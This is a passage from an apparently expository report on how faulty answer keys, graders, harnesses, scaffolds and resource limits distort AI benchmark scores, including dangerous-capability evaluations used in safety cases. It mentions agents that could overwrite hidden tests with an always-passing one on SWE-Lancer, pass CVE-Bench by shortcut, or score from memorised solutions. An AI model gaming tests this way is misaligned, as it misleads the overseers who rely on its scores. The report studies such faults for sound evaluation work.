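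Rankings are less stable when models have similar scores. On a test with 5% wrong keys, a model that solves 98% of the correctly keyed items scores 93.1%, and one that solves 97% scores 92.2%. If the weaker model also matches a fifth of the wrong keys, perhaps because it saw the published answers in training, it gains one percentage point and scores higher than the stronger one. On GSM8K, Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before the revision and the second-highest after it.

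Rankings can also change when errors are more common for one answer than for another. The POPE benchmark tests whether models report objects that aren't in a photograph, using yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the benchmark's 500 photographs by consensus. Among questions with "yes" in the answer key, the key was wrong for 9.3% and the correct answer was unclear for another 13.8%, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% among questions with "no".

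Models that said yes too readily therefore scored too well under the old key. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered yes to 54% of the questions, fell from first to tenth of 17 models after Neuhaus and Hein corrected the key and dropped the unclear questions. A larger model from the same family, which answered yes to 44%, rose from twelfth to second. For most models, these changes almost doubled the number of false reports in the version of the test where the absent objects were chosen at random, so the old key had made the models look more reliable than they were.

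Missing labels can also inflate a model's score, because the model loses no points for missing an object that the annotators also missed. On COCO, all six detectors that Penquitt and colleagues tested scored lower against the fuller labels, and their order barely changed. On KITTI, a set of street scenes, the three detectors trained on the original labels lost between 39 and 51 points, and a more general detector rose from fourth place to first. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable, which fits COCO better than KITTI. Some of the drop on KITTI comes from a change in the labeling rules, since the new labels include objects in regions that the original annotators deliberately left out.

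### Finding faulty questions from the pattern of answers

Re-answering every question takes a lot of work. MMLU, a widely used test of general and professional knowledge, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Truong and colleagues therefore look for faulty questions by examining which ones many models get right and wrong. If stronger models tend to miss a question that weaker ones get right, the answer key is worth rechecking.

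Their method starts from the common practice of summing up a model's performance in one average score. If that score really captures everything the test reveals about a model, then the test measures a single ability, and the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly follows the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. A model with more ability has a better chance of answering each question correctly, so results on two questions should never correlate negatively. Truong and colleagues compute three statistics for each question: its average correlation with the other questions, how those associations compare with what chance would produce, and its correlation with the total score. A negative value marks the question for review.

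They applied the method to nine benchmarks, using the answers of 40 to 91 models, and asked experts to check the 50 questions it flagged as most suspicious on each. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 were faulty, a precision of 84%. That figure applies only to the flagged questions. On GSM8K, the expert found 16 faulty questions that the earlier revision had missed. The method found many of GSM8K's known errors early and then slowed sharply, so a reviewer who stops after 50 questions will miss some.

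The assumption that answers depend on a single ability can fail. With several abilities, correlations between questions stay positive as long as the abilities tend to go together and none lowers scores on any question. Correlations can turn negative when an ability that helps on one question hurts performance on another. For example, a prompt in AIR-Bench, the only safety benchmark among the nine, asks in heavy slang for a stereotyped story about a "bird", meaning a woman. Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds scored better than models that understood the request.

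In that case the question was faulty, but in a test of dangerous knowledge the same pattern could appear on a sound question. A capable model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score zero on a question that a weaker model without such training answers correctly, and the method would then flag the question even though its key is right. The method would also miss a wrong key if every model were marked wrong on that question, because results that don't vary can't correlate with anything. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is more than most developers are likely to run on a confidential test.

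### Wrong keys in a test of dangerous knowledge

Most tests of dangerous knowledge reward a model for matching the answer key, so wrong keys usually lower the score of a model that knows the subject. The loss is the share of wrong keys multiplied by the model's accuracy, so more capable models lose more points. Suppose a developer treats a score of 90% on a virology test as specialist level. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that solves 94% of the questions with correct keys scores 89.3% and passes as safe. A model that solves 40% loses only two points and was never near the threshold.

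The effect of errors in the answer key also depends on how the developer set the threshold. If specialists set it by taking the same test, graded with the same key, they lost points too, and much of the error cancels. This doesn't happen when the threshold is fixed in advance. Developers who replace an outdated test with the questions that current models fail should also expect more wrong answers in the new key, for the reason Guo describes.

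The check that takes the least work is to have specialists re-answer the questions that the model failed. In the virology example, the model failed about 43 questions, 20 of them because of errors in the answer key. Checking only the failures biases the corrected score upward, because it misses points that the model gained from a wrong key. Guo's results for ImageNet-Hard show how large this bias can be. The best model rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when Guo accepted the corrected labels in addition to the original ones. When Guo accepted only the corrected labels and left out photographs with no valid label, the same model rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. For an inability argument, an upward bias is the safer error, since a model that stays below the threshold even after a generous correction is less likely to have scored low because of errors in the key.

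## Checking graders, harness code and test environments

A specialist can check a written question by answering it again. An agent's work usually produces a changed file, an altered database or a captured flag, so a program has to decide whether the agent succeeded, and that program can be wrong even when the task is sound. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that making a test more realistic gives the agent more to see and change, such as files, websites and feedback from the grader, and testers have to check each addition. Hidden tests may reject correct work, and graders may accept an empty answer. Websites that a task depends on may change after the task is released. A bug in the harness can record a crash as a success, even if the agent doesn't cheat.

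### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues gathered the known pitfalls into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of questions about a benchmark's tasks, grading and reporting. They applied it to ten open-source benchmarks, chosen for popularity and to cover different abilities. Seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion. These counts are weak evidence about benchmarks in general because the ten were hand-picked, so the sizes of the errors are more useful. The abstract gives a maximum error of 100% in relative terms, but most of the individual figures are in percentage points or have no stated unit, so comparing them requires care.

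The 38% overestimate for τ-bench is the share of airline tasks that are impossible, which an agent passes by doing nothing. Among retail tasks, the share is 6%. Another 2% of airline tasks ask for some text from the database, and the grader checks only whether the reply contains it, so an agent that prints the whole database passes those too. Adding the 38% and 2% probably gives the 40% overestimate that Zhu and colleagues report without saying whether it is relative or in percentage points. If so, both figures are in percentage points and apply to agents with no ability. These tasks inflate a competent agent's score by less, because an agent that reads the fare rules and correctly refuses to change a ticket deserves to pass.

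OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer. In its Chrome browser section, 13 of 46 tasks no longer worked because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions, while the graders still checked for particular elements of the old pages. Zhu and colleagues say that this understated the best open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. But 13 of 46 is also 28%, so the figure is best read as an upper limit, which the agent would reach only by solving every broken task after its repair.

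Other faults overstated the scores. KernelBench evaluates programs written for graphics chips. It tests them on random numbers, but always with the same array shapes and memory layouts. It therefore passed programs that would fail on other inputs, which inflated the measured share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. SWE-Lancer kept its hidden tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. By replacing them with a test that always passes, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work.

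CVE-Bench, in which agents exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications, is the benchmark closest to a test of dangerous capabilities. Two faults in it made models look more dangerous than they were. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the pause command without checking that the command had run, which overstated success by about 33 percentage points. In another attack, the agent has to make the application contact a forbidden server, but agents could pass by contacting the server themselves. Zhu and colleagues noticed this because agents passed the task in every trial run.

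### Hidden tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and two sets of hidden tests decide whether its change works. One set checks that the rest of the code still behaves as before. The other set contains tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. These tests came with the project developers' own fix, so they can check for details of that fix that aren't in the report. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 without major problems as SWE-bench Verified.

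OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 of the 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, only a particular implementation could pass the tests. For example, one task requires a tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. One description came from a single bug report, although the original fix had dealt with three. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

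The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model often failed them. If the engineers' judgement is right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%, have a flaw. The share that reject correct fixes is probably not much higher than 16%, since o3 reliably passed the tests of the other 362 tasks. But tests that are too weak would mostly be among those unaudited tasks, because models pass them easily. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix.

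A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so progress may have seemed to slow because scores were nearing this ceiling. But models can also pass a flawed task if they have seen its solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which adds 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Readers can't tell from a single score whether overly strict tests understate a model's ability more than memorised solutions overstate it.

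### Five counts of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI, and then audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and those 286 were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five software engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises this as about 30%, and it withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts may be too low.

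Other people have counted faults in the same benchmark. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a corrected version called SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose makers collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 of those because the tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24% after an audit of the whole set. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a revision that repaired or removed far more tasks, 480 in total.

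| Who counted | What counted as a fault | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro Verified | Publicly reported and revised | 14% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | Unsolvable | 15–24% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken | 34% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Repaired or removed | 66% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. The second version removed only 89 tasks and repaired and kept 391, and a maintainer may repair a task even if its fault would rarely change a grade. The lower rows of evidence about unsolvable tasks therefore give a better base rate than the 66% for tasks that wrongly fail a capable model.

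Even a broken task is often passable. Let *b* be the share of broken tasks, *a* the share of sound tasks that a model solves, and *g* the share of broken tasks that it passes. Its score is then

$$S = (1-b)\,a + b\,g$$

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3% by the time of OpenAI's audit. Even if that model solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 28% of the broken ones if *b* is 27.4%, or 42% if *b* is 34.1%. Some of these passes come from tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents' review. Other passes may come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models took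 solutions from the projects' commit histories.

Most of these counts depend on someone's opinion of what a fair test would accept. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) requires more evidence in its audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training models. It counts a test as too strict only if an AI agent has written an alternative fix and run the test on it, and the fix failed. Of 2,265 tasks, 1,091 (48%) had such tests, and agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models agreed on 963 (43%). A model still has to judge whether the alternative fix is valid. SWE-Gym is training data and never had the expert review that produced SWE-bench Verified, so the 48% is a better guide to unreviewed tasks than to published tests.

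### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

Some of the researchers behind the audit of 2,500 AI papers have also built a tool that checks benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 read the instructions, environment and grading of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged a major issue, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 8,819 tasks (25.7%). In another 15.1% of tasks, the worst issue it flagged was minor, meaning that someone with enough expertise could work around it.

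The rate was 14.1% for coding tasks, 20.6% for tasks with agents and tools, and 42.2% for tasks that test safety or alignment. About half of the issues in the safety tasks concern evaluation. Wang and colleagues attribute these issues to model graders of unknown reliability and to tests that cover too little. The 42.2% therefore depends partly on how severely Claude judges other models used as graders.

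Most of these flags were never confirmed. Wang and colleagues compared their tool's findings with lists of known faults in three benchmarks, two of them from BenchGuard, another auditing tool. Between 41% and 58% of the findings matched a listed fault exactly, and the tool found 63% to 83% of the listed faults. The lists are incomplete, so some of the unmatched findings are real. If half of the flagged tasks were faulty and the tool caught 65% of all faulty tasks, the corrected rate of faulty tasks would be about 20%. This estimate is rough because the comparison used an earlier model and counted findings instead of tasks.

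The rate for coding is low because the tool read the 168 benchmarks' files without running anything, and it may only become clear that a test is too strict when it rejects a working program. Average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 rose by 9.9% and 9.6% after Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks. This does not prove that the flags were right, since removing hard but sound tasks would also raise the average.

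### Harness code that records the wrong result

A fault in the harness can affect every result, not just the result of one task. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a harness they wrote to compare AI agents on machine-learning research, with one part in Python and the other in Go. A default value in one part hid the verdict computed by the other, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Tests of the separate parts and of the whole system missed this, as did inspection of the output, and the researchers found it only by going through the database. They also suspected a bug when scores would not rise above 90.5% of the best published result, but the harness was working correctly, and the limit came from a component that the model kept choosing.

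Nobody seems to have measured how many harnesses contain a bug that changes results. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) analyses problems reported by users and finds that 43.3% of those involving faulty algorithms arose where the harness scores an individual answer. That figure helps show where to look first, but it does not measure how many scores are wrong. One example concerns BBQ, a test of social bias in which the correct answer is often that the text does not say. The LM Eval harness looked for these "unknown" answers at fixed positions in a list, but the dataset had a different layout, so the code silently misclassified more than 8,000 cases.

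In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a hastily written scorer searched the models' output for answers with a single text pattern. The scorer recorded no "unknown" answers in any of the three agent frameworks tested, and the frameworks at first seemed to make the models much more biased. Its errors of 32–41 percentage points were large enough to change the ranking of the frameworks.

The database fault in Chen's harness inflated some agents' scores more than others. Correcting it lowered the four agents' scores by 24 to 34 points each, and one agent that had led another by 0.3 points then trailed it by 8.8. Chen's replay of the recorded actions was faithful, since all 33,402 tool responses matched the stored ones character for character.

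Chen then wrote eight checks for graders. Five test whether grading disturbs what it measures. For example, grading the same attempt twice should give the same verdict, and the order of the attempts should not affect the verdicts. The other three use attempts with known outcomes. An attempt that achieves nothing must fail, while the reference solution and a correct answer in an accepted alternative spelling must both pass.

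To measure how well the checks work, Chen planted seven kinds of fault in three graders. The checks caught 54 of the 57 variants that behaved differently from the original. The three misses were the same fault in each grader, which makes the grader hide its own crash. The check for that fault relies on detecting a crash, and when it detects none, it records that it doesn't apply. Chen designed the planted faults himself, so the result is weak evidence of how well the checks catch faults that nobody has thought of. He also could not get the method to work on a second benchmark, written by other people.

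### Tests that decay after release

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, was prepared with unusual care. People and language models reviewed the tasks, and testers tried to cheat on them. Within months, the public issue trackers had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined these reports with records of agents' attempts and an AI-assisted audit, and repaired 28 tasks (31%).

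In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the tests did not match. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, but its tests also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions did not mention. Twelve tasks relied on a software package, website or other outside resource that had changed since the release. Eight allowed too little memory, disk space or time even for a correct solution. Some tasks had more than one of these faults.

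Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Individual scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and rankings by up to three places, although the overall order stayed much the same. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change. On each of these tasks, at most 15% of attempts passed before the repair and more than half passed afterwards, because the old tests had rejected valid solutions.

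The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents rarely solve anyway, and some repairs made the tests stricter. The old version therefore understated strong agents' scores the most, as wrong answer keys also do.

Buchanan and colleagues conclude that a benchmark needs maintenance like any other software, with numbered releases, a public record of changes and regular reruns of the reference solutions. Reruns are a good way to catch drift, because a change that breaks a task usually breaks its reference solution too. Maintainers could instead freeze every package and website, but the test would then grow less like the world it is meant to represent. After a repair, scores on the new version are not directly comparable with scores on the old one. A safety case that relies on a low score should therefore include the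 benchmark's version number and evidence of a recent successful run of the reference solutions, since tasks that once worked can break within months.

The same researchers examined 34 randomly chosen tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. Two bugs in shared grading code together affected 13 tasks. One grader ran the agent's program twice, and another mishandled special characters. Collections like this make common-cause errors more likely, because results that appear to support each other may depend on the same few lines of code.

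### Which faults hide a dangerous capability

The table groups the faults by their usual effect on a score. The sizes are not comparable because some are shares of tasks and others are changes in a score.

| Fault | Usual direction | Measured example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details the task omits | Understates | At least 75 of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) |
| Websites or packages change | Understates | 13 of 46 OSWorld browser tasks (Zhu and colleagues); 12 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks (Buchanan and colleagues) |
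| Memory, disk or time too tight | Understates | 8 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks (Buchanan and colleagues) |
| Tests check too little | Overstates | 31 points on KernelBench (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Grader accepts empty work | Overstates | 38% of τ-bench airline tasks (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Agent can overwrite the tests | Overstates | Up to 100% on SWE-Lancer (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Model remembers the solution | Overstates | 31 tasks for GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) |
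| Harness grades the wrong database state | Overstates | 29 points (Chen) |
| Code misreads the model's answer | Either | 32–41 points (*Safety Under Scaffolding*) |

Faults that raise scores do not reliably cancel faults that lower them. A model cannot have memorized solutions to a new benchmark with private tasks, so overly strict grading would lower its score with nothing to offset the error. Many evaluations of dangerous capabilities are private for good reason, so they could understate a model's abilities by more than experience with public benchmarks suggests.

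Running an agent that does nothing exposes many of the faults that overstate scores, and running the reference solution exposes drift and tight resource limits. Neither run reveals a test that is too strict, because the test is built to accept the reference solution. To find that fault, someone has to solve the task a different way and check whether the grader accepts the result, as the SWE-Gym audit did. In a cyber evaluation, a developer could ask a security expert who has not seen the reference solutions to attempt a sample of the challenges the model failed. If the grader rejects the expert's working attack, it may also have rejected working attacks by the model.

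## Comparing implementations and statistical analyses

Two teams can get different scores from the same test even when its questions are sound, its answer key is correct and its grader is fair. Often neither team has made a mistake, and the scores differ because each team writes its own prompt, chooses tools and time limits, and decides how to turn passes and failures into a reported number.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues documented the problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that starts off a computer's random choices. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the averages differed enough to look like results from two different algorithms. Public implementations of the same algorithm also gave very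 different results.

A similar discrepancy appeared in language-model testing in 2023. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored about 64% on MMLU with the benchmark's original code and about 49% with the LM Eval harness. The original code compared the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D, while the harness compared its probabilities for the full text of the answers. Both are reasonable ways to determine which answer a model has chosen.

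### Prompts, answer parsing and access to the model

Epoch AI compared four public programs that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Only two of them prompt the model to think step by step. The default temperature, which sets how random the model's word choices are, is 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1 in the other. Each program also needs a rule for finding the answer in the model's reply, usually a text pattern, which can be more or less strict.

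On a test this simple, the prompt makes little difference to a modern model's score. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%. That spread could be chance, because a single run of 198 questions has a 95% margin of error of about six points either way, and repeated runs of one implementation varied about as much.

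How evaluators access a model can cause larger differences. Many companies host open models, and Epoch AI found that a model's score depended on the host. Some hosts refused requests when busy, cut replies short, or allowed shorter replies than they advertised. One never received the correct setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same score. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then scored it as a wrong answer, so a busy server could lower a model's score. For its published results, it keeps retrying until almost no errors remain. Hosts had the most trouble with recently released models, which are also the models people most want to evaluate.

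The programming interface through which the harness sends requests to the model also affects scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own interface and the one that most hosts share. Both companies have an interest in showing their models at their best, but a tester who uses the wrong interface will get less than the model's full performance without seeing an error message.

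Numerical precision has a smaller effect. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Spreading a model over a different number of chips changes that order. If two words are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. A temperature of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee identical results. Epoch AI describes the effect of different chip arrangements on scores as measurable but small.

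### How much the scaffold changes an agent's score

Epoch AI found that the scaffold affected agents' scores more than any other part of a benchmark's set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Published SWE-bench Verified scores may also cover different tasks. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems, while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results for 484. Epoch AI also made major upgrades to its scaffold in February 2026, so a higher score after that date may not mean a better model.

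Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the software around the model often matters more than the choice among leading models. They write the score as *B*(*M*, *H*), for model *M* and harness *H* (a term that for them includes the scaffold), and split its variance into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}_H[B]\big) + \mathrm{Var}_H\big(\mathbb{E}_M[B]\big) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{model} \times \text{harness})$$

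The first part comes from differences between models, averaged over harnesses, and the second from differences between harnesses, averaged over models. The interaction term accounts for the possibility that a harness helps some models more than others. For example, a harness that makes the model check its own work helps an overconfident model more than a cautious one. Zhang and colleagues claim that for comparable models the last two parts together exceed the first.

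Some of their evidence comes from SWE-Bench Pro, where six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with the same scaffold, a spread of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with that scaffold and 55.4%, or 9.5 points more, with Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini's score fell by nearly 48 points when testers replaced a scaffold made for software work with a general-purpose one.

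These examples don't fully support the claim. The six models were close together partly because they were all at the top of the ranking, and restricting the claim to comparable models guarantees that the variance between models will be small. The pairs of scaffolds also include some of the largest gaps reported. Buchanan and colleagues cite the original Terminal-Bench study as finding that, on average, the choice of harness matters less than the choice of model. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that a lead of a few points between two agents is weak evidence about the models unless both used the same harness.

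Zhang and colleagues recommend either running every model in one fixed harness or testing each model in several and reporting how much the scores vary. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and the leading commercial products to find out what a model can do at its best. An inability argument must rest on the model's best performance, since an attacker can use whichever scaffold works best. Even the highest score from several scaffolds is only a lower limit on the model's ability, because somebody may build a better scaffold after release.

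### Time and memory limits

Agents write and run programs during a test, so their scores also depend on the computer they run on. Anthropic measured this effect after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official ranking (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026). The benchmark recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as a strict maximum and stopped any attempt that exceeded it, even for a moment. The official system allowed attempts to exceed it briefly.

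Anthropic then ran one Claude model with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, and kept everything else the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement. At three times the recommended resources, the share of attempts that crashed because of infrastructure problems fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

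Beyond that point the success rate rose by almost 4 points, while the crash rate fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let the agent use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software packages, so the memory limit affects what the evaluation tests. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science tools and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

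The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of differences below 3 points on agent benchmarks until they know the configurations matched. Its staff also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they haven't measured this.

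Time limits can have a much larger effect. Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the repaired Terminal-Bench in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's own Terminus-2, and Codex scored about 20 points higher. Most of the gap closed when they allowed up to 32 times the standard time. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2, the slower harness, had mostly been running out of time on tasks the model could solve. Across all harnesses, more than half of the failed attempts at the standard limit ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% for Google's Gemini CLI to 68% for Claude Code.

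Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench follows Anthropic's method for setting resource limits, which is to run the tasks with ample resources and then choose limits that don't change the scores. That works for comparing agents, but in a test of dangerous capabilities the relevant limits are those of a real attacker, who may have days to spend on one target. A developer who reports a low score should also report how many attempts timed out and rerun those with more time.

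### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

The largest recent dispute about a harness was over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, built a simple harness that works the same way for every developer's model.

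OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces its models' low scores, which had puzzled the company, to the way the harness handled memory. After every action the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When the researchers kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long, instead of deleting the oldest part, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced a sixth as much output.

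OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later measured a similar effect itself. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses the developer's own memory-management features. In the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort the testers allowed. In the other harness, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to none. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

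ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, because the standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Both harnesses are sound, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

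If these games tested a dangerous capability and the developer had set a threshold of 80%, Astra's score on the standard harness would have been low enough for release. Customers would then have used it with retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI turns on in its own products.

### How METR's analysis turns attempts into hours

A statistical analysis involves similar decisions. METR's time horizon is a good example because METR has published its code and examined its own assumptions in detail. The curve given at the start of the report is logistic in the logarithm of the human time, and METR fits it separately for each model by choosing the horizon *h* and the slope β. Until March 2026, according to METR, the code chose them by maximising

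$$C \sum_t w_t \big[ S_t \ln p_t + (1 - S_t) \ln (1 - p_t) \big] - \beta^2$$

Here *p* is the success rate that the curve predicts for a task, *S* is the share of attempts that succeeded, and *w* is a weight that keeps a group of similar tasks from counting too heavily. The sum measures how well the curve fits. The last term is the mistaken penalty on steep curves, a form of regularisation. Its influence depends on *C*, which METR raised from 10 to 100,000 to make the penalty negligible. The penalty had inflated recent models' horizons, which fell by up to 20% after the correction. It had also lowered the horizons of weak models, because a flatter curve for a model that fails most tasks reaches 50% at a shorter length.

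The correction left Claude Opus 4.6 with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. On the same curve, the model completes tasks of roughly 70 minutes 80% of the time, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, it would still succeed on about 37% of 30-hour tasks, and METR's suite contains nothing longer. The suite therefore has few tasks that the model usually fails, so the estimated 50% horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

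Very easy tasks have a surprising influence on the time-horizon estimate. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks of a minute or two, so a few careless failures on them flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

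METR then tried other curves, some of which allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. To compare the curves, METR left out one group of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The curve that predicted best used one slope for all models, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

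The choice of tasks matters as much. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Removing them cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes most models' horizons by only 5–10%. Most of the drop comes from five machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised these five. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation work elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

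### Noise in the human times

The task lengths are themselves imprecise measurements. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no usable time for a task, a researcher estimates one. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of 4. Most of the long tasks rely on estimates. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

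Random errors in the estimated lengths don't cancel out for the longest tasks. A task estimated at 20 hours could be a 12-hour task that someone overestimated or a 33-hour task that someone underestimated. The first is more likely, because the suite contains more 12-hour tasks than 33-hour tasks. The tasks with the longest estimates are therefore shorter on average than estimated, and a strong model that solves them gets credit for solving longer tasks than it did.

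To estimate how noise in the task lengths affects the time horizon, METR added more random noise, recorded how the horizon changed, and extended the trend back to zero noise. This lowers the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, because when METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled.

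| Analysis of the same Claude Opus 4.6 results | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
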